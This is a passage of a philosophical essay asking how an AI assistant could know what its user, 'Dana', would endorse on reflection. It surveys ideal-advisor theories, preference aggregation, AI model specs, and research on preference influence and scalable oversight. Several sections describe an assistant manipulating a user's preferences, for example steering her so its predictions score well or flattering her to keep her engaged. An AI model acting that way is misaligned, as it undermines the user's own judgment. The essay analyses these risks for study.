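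Smith now argues for some shared desires in a different way. He thinks we can rank agents by a standard that comes from what an agent is, just as we can rank parasites by how well they live off their hosts. The best agents do what they have most reason to do, and would still do so if their circumstances were different. Conflicts with other people, or with their own future desires, could prevent this. He concludes that ideal agents want everyone to be able to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires, and want not to interfere with anyone who is doing so.

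One could accept that this makes someone a good example of an agent and still ask why people should want to be one. Even if the argument succeeds, Smith's ideal agents also have other desires and have to balance them all according to their strength. A wish for Dana to be more capable favours lessons, while a wish not to interfere with what she wants now favours the script. Two ideal versions of her could have both wishes and weigh them differently.

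### Egan's relativism

*Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (Egan 2012) describes two problems that theories defining value by our responses can face if people don't converge. If something is a value only when everyone is disposed to respond to it in a certain way, there may be no values at all. If each speaker uses "value" to mean only what produces that response in them, people who seem to disagree about what is valuable aren't contradicting each other.

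Egan's solution is to treat beliefs about value as beliefs that people have about themselves. Suppose Dana thinks that being able to program is valuable, and her colleague Omar thinks it isn't. Jabbari, Javadi and Legenhausen (2022), in *Relativism of Values and De Se Attitudes*, explain that on Egan's account, which builds on David Lewis's theory of value, Dana is attributing to herself the property of being disposed to desire to desire this ability. Omar is denying that he has it. If Dana has the property and Omar lacks it, they are both right, but their views are still incompatible because no one person could be right to hold both. Egan (2021), in *What Kind of Relativism is Right for You?*, gives a simpler example. To accept that Vegemite is tasty, you have to think of yourself as disposed to enjoy it.

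The main rival to Egan's account is contextualism, the view that Dana's word "valuable" just means valuable by her standards. Egan objects that a psychologist who reports Dana's standards could then assert the same thing as Dana without valuing anything. Jabbari and colleagues argue that Egan's own account faces similar objections, and that any way he finds to avoid them would also be open to contextualists.

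Even if Egan is right about Dana and Omar, Dana's three reflections raise a different problem, because they involve one person deciding on one Monday. She is disposed to endorse lessons under one set of conditions and the script under another. We can't say whether she has the property Egan describes until we know which conditions count.

Egan compares his view with a view of John MacFarlane's that people can be right to say something and later be obliged to take it back. That seems to fit Dana if she says after ten minutes that the script is best and takes it back after a year. But it doesn't help her assistant, which has to decide what to do before then.

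### Three rankings and a circle

So far we have considered only which option Dana would endorse under each specification. Her full rankings contain more information. Let A be the plain script, B lessons, C the script with an explanation, and R a refusal to help. Suppose she would rank them as follows.

| Specification | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | A | B | C | R |
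| A year | B | C | A | R |
| Talk with her adviser | C | A | B | R |

All three specifications rank A, B and C above refusal (R), but they differ on each of the three pairs among A, B and C. Unanimity therefore establishes only that refusal is the worst option.

Majority voting seems to do better if we compare only A and B, but with all three options the result depends on which pair we vote on first. Two of the three specifications prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If we put two options to a vote and then match the winner against the third, the third always wins. For example, if we start with A against B, A wins and then loses to C.

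We could instead give each option three points for coming first, two for second, one for third and none for last. A, B and C then get six points each. Any other rule that treats the specifications equally and the options equally will also produce a tie, because the example is symmetrical.

The Marquis de Condorcet described circles of this kind in elections in 1785. In the twentieth century, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result. Suppose a rule respects unanimous preferences, compares each pair of options only by how the voters rank that pair, and prevents any single voter from always getting their way. If there are at least three options, the rule will fail to produce a consistent ranking for some sets of voters' rankings. The points rule, for example, always gives a consistent ranking, but how it ranks A and B can depend on where voters place C. Arrow's result also applies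 when the voters are Dana's idealized selves.

Suppose we add a fourth specification, in which Dana spends a month thinking about how much she depends on her assistant. She ranks the options B, C, R, A, placing refusal above the plain script because it would push her to learn. B and C still rank above R in all four specifications, but A no longer does. The assistant therefore still has no reason to refuse if it can teach or explain. If Dana needs the script in five minutes, however, and there is only time for A or R, the assistant can no longer use unanimity to choose. Adding a fifth specification that ranked refusal first would leave no unanimous verdicts.

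Adding specifications can remove unanimous verdicts but can never create them, because any verdict on which the larger set agrees is one on which the smaller set already agreed. Someone who admits many specifications will therefore reach few conclusions, though those few will depend less on which specifications they happened to consider. Excluding a specification for a good reason can restore a verdict. If the fourth Dana preferred refusal to the script only because she wrongly believed that the assistant was about to shut down, we could exclude her and again conclude that the script is better than refusal.

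The fourth specification has a different effect on majority voting. B now ties with A by two votes to two and beats C by three to one, so no other option beats B. However, we could get a similar result without any new way for Dana to reflect. Suppose we return to the original three specifications and replace the one-year one with three of eleven, twelve and thirteen months, all with the same ranking. Lessons now beat the script by three votes to two and the explained script by four to one, but only because we counted the same opinion three times. We have learned nothing new about Dana. Unlike with citizens, there is no obvious way to count the ways in which someone might reflect.

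### Accepting vagueness

Perhaps we should accept that what Dana would endorse on reflection is vague. Carlsmith points out that many things are vague, and that there are bald people even though it is indeterminate exactly who counts as bald. If "better for Dana" is vague in the same way, then applying the supervaluation method used earlier for ties to her original three specifications makes it true that refusal is worst, and neither true nor false that lessons are best.

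Carlsmith also expects many possible idealized selves to agree on a good deal. It seems unlikely that many of his idealized selves would want to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as possible. So he can say that it would be a mistake for him to spend his life eating bricks, even if his idealized selves disagree about things he can't yet understand.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks we can conclude nothing without an exact definition of reflection. But with baldness, the unclear cases lie between large numbers of clear ones, whereas all three options Dana is seriously considering are unclear. She hardly needed to consider an idealized self to know that she would rather have help than be refused it.

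It also rarely matters whether a man with thinning hair counts as bald, but it would if a charity gave free hats to bald men, because someone would have to decide who got one. Dana's assistant has to make a decision like this every Monday. Accepting vagueness doesn't settle where the cutoff should be or which specifications to admit. Ordinary usage probably excludes reflecting while drunk, but it doesn't settle whether two minutes of reflection would be enough.

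### Acting only on what every specification supports

A cautious agent might act only where all the specifications agree. This avoids some of the problems with voting. Counting the year of reflection three times makes no difference, and we don't have to compare how strongly Dana would feel under each specification. The rule resembles a weaker claim that Sobel suggests Smith could have made, that people have a reason to do something if and only if all rational agents would converge on a desire to do it. Disagreement about ice cream would then not remove everyone's reason to avoid pain.

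The disadvantage of requiring every specification to agree is that a single eccentric one can block a conclusion that all the others support. Someone still has to choose which specifications to include.

Someone also has to choose a default for when the specifications conflict, and in Dana's case that default largely determines the outcome. Suppose the assistant continues with whatever it did last week unless Dana would favour a change under all three specifications. If it has been writing scripts, it will continue, because the ten-minute Dana would object to any change. If it has been giving lessons, the Dana who reflected for a year would object to stopping. If it has been refusing to help, all three versions of Dana would want it to change, but they would not agree on what it should do instead.

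Carlsmith suggests that his plausible idealized selves may agree in another way. Any of them might create a better world, from his present point of view, than he would without further reflection. If so, he might do well to defer to any of them, even one picked at random. This could help someone whose unreflective choice would be very bad. It is less helpful to Dana, because two of her three reflections would reject the plain script she already wants in favour of an explained one.

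### A parliament of idealized selves

If the idealized selves can't all agree, they could negotiate. crazy88's essay describes a parliament for one person, inspired by an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI would simulate many versions of Dana, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths. Some of them would join the parliament, where they would vote and trade with one another.

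Trading can achieve what a simple vote can't. Suppose forty of the next fifty Mondays will be busy and ten quiet. The ten-minute Dana minds giving up the script mainly when she is busy, and the year-long Dana thinks ten lessons would teach her most of what she wants to know. They could agree on lessons on the quiet Mondays and scripts on the rest. Both may prefer this to tossing a coin between fifty scripts and fifty lessons.

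But what they agree on depends on what happens if they don't agree. The ten-minute Dana has no need to offer anything if the assistant will keep writing scripts, but she has a good reason to compromise if it will toss the coin. Someone has to choose this fallback before the negotiations start.

The parliament avoids several of Sobel's objections to a single adviser, because no member has to live every life. However, crazy88 accepts that members who have lived only some lives may misjudge the others. A Dana who became a programmer might not know what she missed by not running a choir. Anyone who simulates the members may also have responsibilities towards them, if simulating them accurately means creating beings whose interests matter.

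Who gets a seat matters a great deal. crazy88 warns that choosing members at random might lead to "a vote by the mad" if most of the lives Dana could live would drive her insane. We could require members to be sane, but we would then need a standard of sanity. We would also have to decide less obvious cases, such as whether to give a seat to the Dana who has read the novel that turns people into egoists, and how many seats to give to versions of her that differ only in having reflected for a month longer.

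Even with the membership settled, we would have to decide how much weight each vote has. Giving more weight to those who have reflected for longer assumes that longer reflection is better. Weighting votes by how strongly each member feels brings back the problem of comparing how much different versions of the same person care. If each of the three original Danas scored the options from 0 to 10, for example, we would need to know whether a 7 from one meant the same strength of feeling as a 7 from another.

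| Option | Ten minutes | A year | Adviser | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: script | 10 | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| B: lessons | 6 | 10 | 2 | 18 |
| C: script with explanation | 2 | 6 | 10 | 18 |
| R: refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we decide that the year-long Dana cares twice as much as the others, we double her scores. The totals become 20 for the script, 28 for lessons and 24 for the explained script, so lessons win. If we double the ten-minute Dana's scores instead, the script wins, and if we double the scores of the Dana who talked to her adviser, the explained script wins. Using the same scale for everyone, as in the table, is also a decision about how much each of them cares.

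Carlsmith doubts that we could identify a best set of rules for such a parliament without making value judgments. But this doesn't make all rules equally good. People who can't agree on a voting procedure may still all reject one that would make them all lose horribly. In Dana's parliament, that would exclude a rule that selected refusal when every member preferred every other option.

crazy88's essay offers the parliament as a procedure for an AI, not as a definition of what is good for a person. A somewhat arbitrary choice of members and weights may therefore be acceptable, especially if we try several reasonable choices and they lead to similar results. In Dana's case they would not.

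### Leaving the choice to Dana

Carlsmith favours treating idealized selves as possible advisers, none of whom has final authority. He borrows a distinction between passive and active ethics from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In passive ethics, people try to discover and conform to an existing standard, including what their idealized selves would want, while in active ethics they choose what to stand for.

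A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed by the thought that his own idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend could reject this self's values, along with whatever parts of himself had produced them. Carlsmith thinks this would be true even if every idealization led to the same Voldemort. On his view, convergence would show what we would become, but we would still have to decide how to respond to it.

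He doesn't think we should ignore our idealized selves. He sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and has unlimited patience, but isn't much cleverer than he is. If this ghost told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. He then imagines letting the ghost copy itself, alter its own mind and build a civilization. He trusts the ghosts at first, but less and less as they become harder to understand. Dana could likewise give a lot of weight to what she would think after a good night's sleep, and much less to what she would think with a brain the size of a galaxy.

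Carlsmith expects that we can distinguish a choice like Dana's, where no standard determines what to choose, from merely picking between two identical things, because we aren't indifferent between the options. This is a reply to the objection that without such a standard, her choice will be arbitrary. Dana might care deeply about becoming someone who can write her own scripts, even though she knows that another way of reflecting would have led her to care more about her free time. She can also still make ordinary mistakes, like the man with the petrol.

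This seems to be the best response for someone in Dana's position, but it means giving up the definition of a person's good that ideal-advisor theories were meant to provide. If Dana is free to reject her idealized self's verdict, that verdict doesn't define what is good for her. The response also helps little when the person can't choose. A doctor treating an unconscious patient might have to rely on whatever the plausible idealizations agree on, and on some rule for where they disagree.

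Letting Dana choose still requires decisions about how she does so. If the assistant tells her all three verdicts and asks what she wants, she will reflect under another set of conditions. Her answer has a different kind of authority from the three verdicts, since she will actually have given it and will have to live with the result. But it may depend on whether the assistant asks her before or after lunch, and whether it mentions the script or the lessons first.

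## Can an AI system find out what its user would endorse?

If the assistant could predict Dana's answers, it would not have to decide whether to ask her before or after lunch. AI developers expect their models to make such judgments. Askell and colleagues accept that a person may rely on Claude in ways the person would endorse on reflection. In their example, which is very close to Dana's case, someone who asks for a piece of code might not want to learn how to write it.

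### What the coding example settles

The example supports writing the script by default. Claude should not assume that everyone who asks for code would, on reflection, prefer a lesson. Askell and colleagues then describe two exceptions. Either the person has said that they want to improve their own abilities, or Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest. For example, if someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of it.

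Both exceptions leave a lot to judgment. Suppose Dana remarked in March that she would like to understand these scripts one day, and has asked for a finished one every Monday since. She has expressed a desire to learn, but her thirty requests are some evidence that she doesn't want to learn now. The second exception depends on what is good for her, which may differ from what she would endorse. If she would endorse relying on the assistant however long she thought about it, but relying on it was still bad for her, the two tests would conflict.

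The passage doesn't specify how long Dana reflects, what she knows, whom she talks to, or whether she is considering one Monday or fifty. This fits the rest of the document, in which Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, because people who write rules often fail to foresee the situations the rules will apply to. A rule requiring ten minutes of reflection and knowledge of the basic facts might suit a decision about a spreadsheet, but it would be absurd for someone deciding whether to end a marriage. Askell and colleagues accept that judgment is less predictable and harder to evaluate. If one conversation with Claude led to a script for Dana and an identical one led to a lesson, it would be hard to say which response had followed the constitution.

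Claude can also avoid some bad responses without predicting anything about Dana in particular. Askell and colleagues suggest that it draw on what people have learned about being a good presence in someone's life. People generally see flattery and encouraging isolation as corrosive, and moralizing as disrespectful. These judgments rule out flattering Dana so that she keeps coming back, or lecturing her about self-reliance when she asks for a script. They don't rank the script, the lessons and the explained script, since a good friend might offer any of them. Claude should ask when there is genuine ambiguity.

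### Instructions as the clearest signal

OpenAI gives more weight to what the user has asked for. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced an October 2026 revision of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The revised version treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. On this approach, Dana's request for a script is the best evidence of what she values, and the assistant needs a reason to look beyond it.

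An AI system may look beyond its user's current wishes to some extent. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that tells the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more deliberately. For example, if a user might regret sending an angry email, the model can raise this and help them reflect. But it should not treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

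Anthropic and OpenAI therefore use reflection for somewhat different purposes. In Anthropic's document, whether Dana's reliance is acceptable depends on what she would endorse, so Claude needs a view about that even if she never reflects. In OpenAI's, the model uses the prediction mainly to decide when to invite her to reflect. A rough prediction is good enough for that, because an unnecessary invitation is only a sentence that Dana can ignore. If the assistant predicts that a year of thought would lead her to choose lessons, it should mention lessons and still write the script.

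The contrast is only partial. Askell and colleagues also warn Claude against making too many assumptions about what users "really" want, and OpenAI's models have to predict a good deal about their users' wishes too. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revised Spec explains how past conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of people's preferences, and that OpenAI's models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

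OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* gives a reason for following instructions. If the company trained its models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be making moral judgments on a very broad scale. The same worry applies to judging what is good for users. A company that told its assistant to consult the Dana who had reflected for a year would be deciding, for millions of people, how much skill matters compared with free time. But following instructions isn't neutral either, because it usually favours the Dana who has reflected least, since she types the request.

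Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email seems overdetermined in this way, since an hour's delay, a night's sleep or a talk with a friend would probably all lead to the same regret. Unlike in Dana's case, the model doesn't have to choose among them.

### Looking back from a final moment

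Kanwal and Tran make one version of the idea more exact. They model a person and an AI system over a series of times from 0 to T. The person's preferences at time t are θ_t, and the system's actions can change them. A trajectory, τ, is the whole course of events, including what the system does and how the person's preferences develop. They then define

J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T)

where D_refl measures how dissatisfied the person is with τ when they look back on it with the preferences they have at T. It is high if they would judge some readily available alternative to be better. The system may follow a policy only if J_refl stays within a chosen tolerance.

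Kanwal and Tran leave the exact form of D_refl open. For Dana, we can take her score out of 10 for the best available alternative and subtract her score for what actually happened, counting the result as zero if nothing else was better. Suppose that she would give these scores:

| What the assistant does | When Dana looks back | Score for scripts | Score for lessons | Dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
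| Writes scripts | After one week | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Gives lessons | After one week | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Writes scripts | After five years | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Gives lessons | After five years | 4 | 9 | 0 |

If the tolerance is 1, the assistant may write scripts but not give lessons when T is one week, and the reverse when T is five years. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their measure depends on the horizon, and mention that we could instead require endorsement over a period. A period that included both dates would rule out both options, because Dana would be unhappy with the lessons after a week and with the scripts after five years. A tolerance of 5 would permit both.

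Each row of the table also uses preferences that the assistant helped produce. If five years of scripts had instead left Dana delighted with her free afternoons, so that she rated scripts 8 and lessons 6, her dissatisfaction after five years would be zero either way. She would be like Mary, who was happy with whichever health plan she had been given.

Kanwal and Tran therefore add other constraints, including a limit on influence. It applies to the gap between how the person's preferences would be expected to develop under the system's policy and how they would be expected to develop under a baseline policy. Both the gap at any one time and the sum of the gaps over time are limited. Suppose each month of lessons moves the weight Dana gives to mastering difficult things 0.02 further from where it would have been without any help. If the limit on the gap at any one time is 0.11, the assistant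 would have to stop after five months, because a sixth would widen the gap to 0.12. But Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right baseline in education might be a human tutor. A tutor would presumably change Dana about as much as the assistant would, so there might be hardly any gap, and the lessons could continue.

The formula makes the question precise, but someone still has to choose T, the tolerance, the baseline and the alternatives that count as readily available. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that such choices express normative commitments.

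### The moments that training methods favour

Developers can also choose a moment without noticing. Micah Carroll and colleagues studied this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), on which Kanwal and Tran's model builds. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which each action affects the next situation, and include the person's preferences in the situation. An AI system's actions can then affect the preferences by which the person will judge it.

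As Kanwal and Tran explain, Carroll and colleagues used this model to show that familiar training methods favour people's preferences from different moments. Systems that learn by imitating people, or by inferring goals from their behaviour, favour the early preferences that people reveal in their demonstrations. An assistant that learned this way from Dana's first few Mondays would write scripts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its responses, so it favours their judgments after the interaction. If Dana rated lessons highly after finishing them, this method would favour lessons. Methods typical of recommender systems favour whatever engages people immediately.

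Another option is to make the system short-sighted, so that it has less incentive to shape what people will want later. This reduces performance somewhat. An assistant that considered only the next few minutes would have no reason to manipulate Dana over several months, but also no reason to offer lessons that only become useful after several weeks.

Developers usually choose among these methods based on cost, available data and how well the resulting model performs. They may have no view about whether Dana's first preference has more authority than her last, but their choice can have the same effect as if they did.

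Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining alignment when preferences can change. They found that each either risked encouraging undesirable influence or was too cautious. One of the cautious definitions requires a kind of unanimity. Let V(π, θ) be how good policy π is according to preferences θ. The system may follow π only if

V(π, θ) ≥ V(inaction, θ) for every θ the person might have.

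Inaction always passes this test, because it is exactly as good as itself. But if even one possible Dana would come to resent all help from machines, the test rules out writing a script, giving a lesson or explaining anything. Kanwal and Tran expect the criterion to often recommend inaction in practice.

We could ignore preferences that Dana is very unlikely to develop, but we would need to choose a cutoff. Ignoring those that only manipulation would produce would require an account of what counts as manipulation. The assistant could also change Dana's preferences by doing nothing. If it stayed silent every Monday, Dana would spend an hour tidying the spreadsheet by hand, and a year of that might change her view of programming as much as any lesson.

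### A reflection that only needs computing

In *A Formalization of Indirect Normativity* (2012), Paul Christiano took the opposite approach and tried to fix every condition in advance. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI its goals by describing a process that would determine them, instead of listing the goals. Christiano describes such a process mathematically.

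The first step is to define a person by collecting a very large amount of data about someone's brain and picking out the simple mathematical models that would produce those data. The second step is to define the circumstances. The modelled person is in a simulated environment with an extremely powerful computer, which they can use to do research, create a community of other simulated people, and think for as long as they need. Finally, they output a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. The AI's goal is to maximize the function this process would output.

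The process would take far more computation than anyone could ever have, but nobody has to run it. Its output is a definite mathematical quantity, and an AI could form reasonable beliefs about it, just as mathematicians have beliefs about conjectures they haven't proved. For example, the AI might quickly become confident that the person would not choose a world full of torture, without knowing much else about the output. Christiano later wrote that he didn't think the proposal adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

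We could define Dana's reflection in a similar way. We would take a model of her brain at nine o'clock on Monday morning, put her in a simulated room with a desk, a description of her three options and a year's supply of food, and define her reflective endorsement as whatever she writes on a form at the end of the year. The model includes the fine details of her brain, which an ordinary specification leaves open.

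If the model uses random numbers to represent chance events in the brain, different sets of numbers may lead Dana to different options. We would have no reason to favor one set over the others, so it would again be better to define the output as a probability for each option.

We would also have to make larger choices, such as whether to put an adviser in the room or start the model on Friday afternoon, when Dana is tired. Each version would define a different computation with its own result, and we couldn't work out which one to run just by adding computing power. Christiano's proposal leaves many of these choices to the modelled person, who can decide how to reflect once the process begins. This helps if that person is sensible, but the result may still depend on whom we chose and the conditions we started them in.

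### How accurately models predict people's answers

Since nobody can simulate Dana's brain, an assistant would have to predict her from what it knows about her. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested how well a language model could predict people in this way. They recorded two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and gave the model each person's transcript. The model then predicted how that person would answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

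The model's answers matched the person's about 69 percent of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81 percent of the time. Dividing 69 by 81 gives the 85 percent that Park and colleagues reported as the model's accuracy. The comparison is fair, because we can't expect a model to predict someone's answers better than the person can reproduce them. But people also changed about one answer in five in those two weeks, without anyone asking them to reflect.

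A model that matches most people's answers hasn't always learned much about them as individuals. If 80 percent of Dana's colleagues prefer the script, a model that predicts the script for everyone will be right 80 percent of the time but wrong about everyone who wants something else. We learn more by checking whether the model can predict who prefers the script and who doesn't.

*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (2025), by Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues, reports 19 studies, covering 164 outcomes, that compared people's answers with those of their "digital twins". Each twin was a language model given one participant's answers to many earlier questions. The average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was only about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A correlation of that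 size accounts for about 4 percent of the variation between people. The detailed personal data made the twins somewhat better at predicting how people differed from one another, but did little to improve predictions of individuals' exact answers. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's.

These results don't conflict, because the researchers used different questions and measures of success. The models were much weaker than those available at the end of 2026, so the figures are probably a poor guide to what an assistant could do now, especially one with a year of Dana's conversations to draw on.

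A more lasting limitation is that the models were predicting people's actual attitudes, or their attitudes after a few seconds' thought. Participants answered the survey questions with the information they already had and as much thought as people usually give to surveys. Blair and colleagues came closer to testing reflection when they used people's dialogues about respect to predict their later judgments, but those dialogues lasted only about 16 minutes. A model could predict all of Dana's survey answers correctly without being able to predict what she would think after a year.

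### Does a fixed specification leave only a factual question?

On one view, the work has two parts. First someone chooses a specification s, which is a value judgment. Then the assistant predicts E(s), the option Dana would endorse under s, which is a question of fact. On this view, a better model could improve the prediction as much as we like, but it could not help choose s.

There is a good case for the division. What Dana would endorse after ten minutes or a year with the basic facts is a psychological question, and we could answer it by giving her the facts and the time. Two people could also agree about the value of E for every specification and still disagree about what the assistant should do on Monday. Further predictions about Dana wouldn't settle their disagreement if one trusts long reflection and the other thinks a spreadsheet doesn't warrant it.

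However, the factual part often contains value judgments. We can't predict the result of "a talk with a good adviser" until we know what makes an adviser good, and the same is true of "all the relevant facts" and "without manipulation". We could replace these phrases with neutral descriptions, such as a list of 40 facts and a script for the adviser, but we would have to use our values to write them. If the assistant fills in these gaps itself, it will be making value judgments while appearing only to make predictions.

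Facts can help a great deal in choosing a specification. A model might discover that Dana's ten-minute verdict depends on which option she reads about first, or that her year of reflection would go badly because her job would exhaust her. She would probably then want to discount those verdicts. If the model found that a hundred specifications lead to lessons and only one leads to the script, the choice of specification would matter much less. The model could also work out what Dana herself means by "on reflection".

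Someone who believes that lessons are good or bad for Dana regardless of what she would say about them can also treat the choice of specification as a factual question, because on their view some specifications are more reliable than others. Predicting what Dana would endorse under each specification would not be enough to answer that question.

So the division is useful but not sharp. An assistant can reasonably claim expertise about what Dana would say under exactly described conditions. When it reports what she would endorse "on reflection", it should also state the conditions it is assuming, so that she can reject them.

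### Checking the prediction

Suppose a model much more capable than Dana tells her that if she were fully informed she would want lessons, and gives reasons that she can't fully evaluate. Researchers who study how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves face a similar problem. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra suggested studying it with a method she called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that the model does better than its supervisors but worse than some experts. The supervisors try to get good answers from the model without the experts' help, and the experts then judge how well the supervisors did.

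In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two copies of a language model read a short story and argued for different answers to a question about it. A human judge who had not read the story then chose between the answers. Judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate and 60 percent of the time without help.

The researchers could calculate these figures only because they knew the correct answers. Without those answers, they could have counted how often judges were persuaded, but they could not have told whether a good argument or a clever bad one had persuaded them. Such experiments therefore use questions with known answers, even though the researchers are mainly interested in questions without them. They hope a method that works on these questions will also work on the others.

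To test a model's answer to Dana's question, we would need a standard to check it against. Her agreement with the model isn't a reliable standard, because the model may have talked her into it. The most promising standard is what people actually endorse after a specified reflection. We could recruit a thousand people who face a choice like hers, and have a model predict what each would endorse after a week alone with the facts and after a week with an adviser. We would keep the predictions secret, randomly assign each person to one kind of week, and compare the predictions with what people endorse afterward. If the model is well calibrated, about 70 percent of the people it gave a 70 percent chance of endorsing lessons should endorse them.

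This would work for reflection that lasts a week or, with patience, a year. For longer or stranger reflection, we could only extrapolate. If a model trained on one-day reflections predicted one-week reflections well, and one trained on one-week reflections predicted month-long ones well, we would have some reason to trust the next extrapolation. We would have much less reason to trust a prediction of what Dana would endorse if she knew everything, since no one has ever been in that position.

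We could also include easy cases, such as whether the man with the glass of petrol would still drink it if he knew what it was. A method that got these wrong would be broken, but many bad methods would get them right, for the same reason that the angry email doesn't teach a model much. Even if a model passed every test and predicted all three of Dana's verdicts correctly, the experiment would not contain a correct answer about which one to act on.

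### When the assistant is part of the reflection

In that experiment, the people reflecting never saw the model's predictions, and the model took no part in their reflection. But Dana's assistant talks to her every week, and telling her what she would endorse may change what she endorses.

Suppose Dana trusts the assistant. If it tells her that she would choose lessons on reflection, there is an 80 percent chance that she will think it over and choose lessons. If it tells her that she would choose the script, she is just as likely to choose that. Both predictions are equally likely to be right, so aiming for accuracy gives the assistant no reason to make one rather than the other.

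If Dana tended to do the opposite of what she was told, either announcement would probably be wrong, but an announced probability could still be accurate. Let p be the chance of lessons that the assistant announces, and f(p) the actual chance once she has heard it. If f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p, the only accurate announcement is 50 percent, because f(0.5) = 0.5. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a forecaster can often allow for people's reactions to a public prediction in this way and still be right. As long as f has no sudden jumps, at least one accurate value of p exists, but there may be more than one. If Dana were suggestible, announcements of 20, 50 and 80 percent might all be accurate.

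If the assistant kept its prediction to itself, it would still influence Dana through which facts it mentioned, whether it offered a trial lesson and how enthusiastically it described the lesson. The experiments on AI advice found that even short conversations with a model can change people's views. So the correct prediction of what Dana would endorse after talking to the assistant depends partly on what the assistant is going to say.

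Rewarding an assistant for accurate predictions could make this worse, because the assistant could improve its score by making Dana more predictable. Suppose that after an even-handed conversation she would choose lessons 60 percent of the time, so the assistant's best guess would be right 60 percent of the time. If the assistant dwelt on how tedious the first lesson is, she would choose the script 90 percent of the time, and a prediction of the script would be right 90 percent of the time. Carroll and colleagues raise the more general worry that training methods which treat preferences as fixed can reward systems for influencing them. One remedy is to have a separate system make the predictions, with no contact with Dana and no control over what the assistant tells her.

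We could instead define Dana's reflection to exclude the assistant, and ask what she would endorse if she thought about it alone with a notebook. The assistant then couldn't change the answer by talking to her, at least if we start from Dana as she was before she first used it. But she would also lose what may be her best source of information. If she now talks over most of her decisions with the assistant, reflecting without it might seem as artificial to her as reflecting without her friends.

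The assistant could instead focus less on predicting the user's reflection and more on helping the user reflect well. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* proposes text for documents like Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Under this proposal, the model is a thoughtful and caring adviser who leaves the decision to the user. It should often ask questions first and help people think more clearly, but it should give a recommendation if they want one and it knows enough about their situation. This still requires some view of what good advice is, because users whose adviser always mentions the long-term benefits of learning will differ after a year from users whose adviser always mentions the time it takes.

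On Monday morning, the assistant might send Dana her script with a note saying that it will break if anyone renames a column, and offering to spend ten minutes showing her how to fix it. If she accepts, the assistant will learn something about what she wants, and what she wants may change slightly. If she ignores the offer for fifty Mondays, that is fairly good evidence either that she doesn't want lessons or that she has stopped reading the notes.
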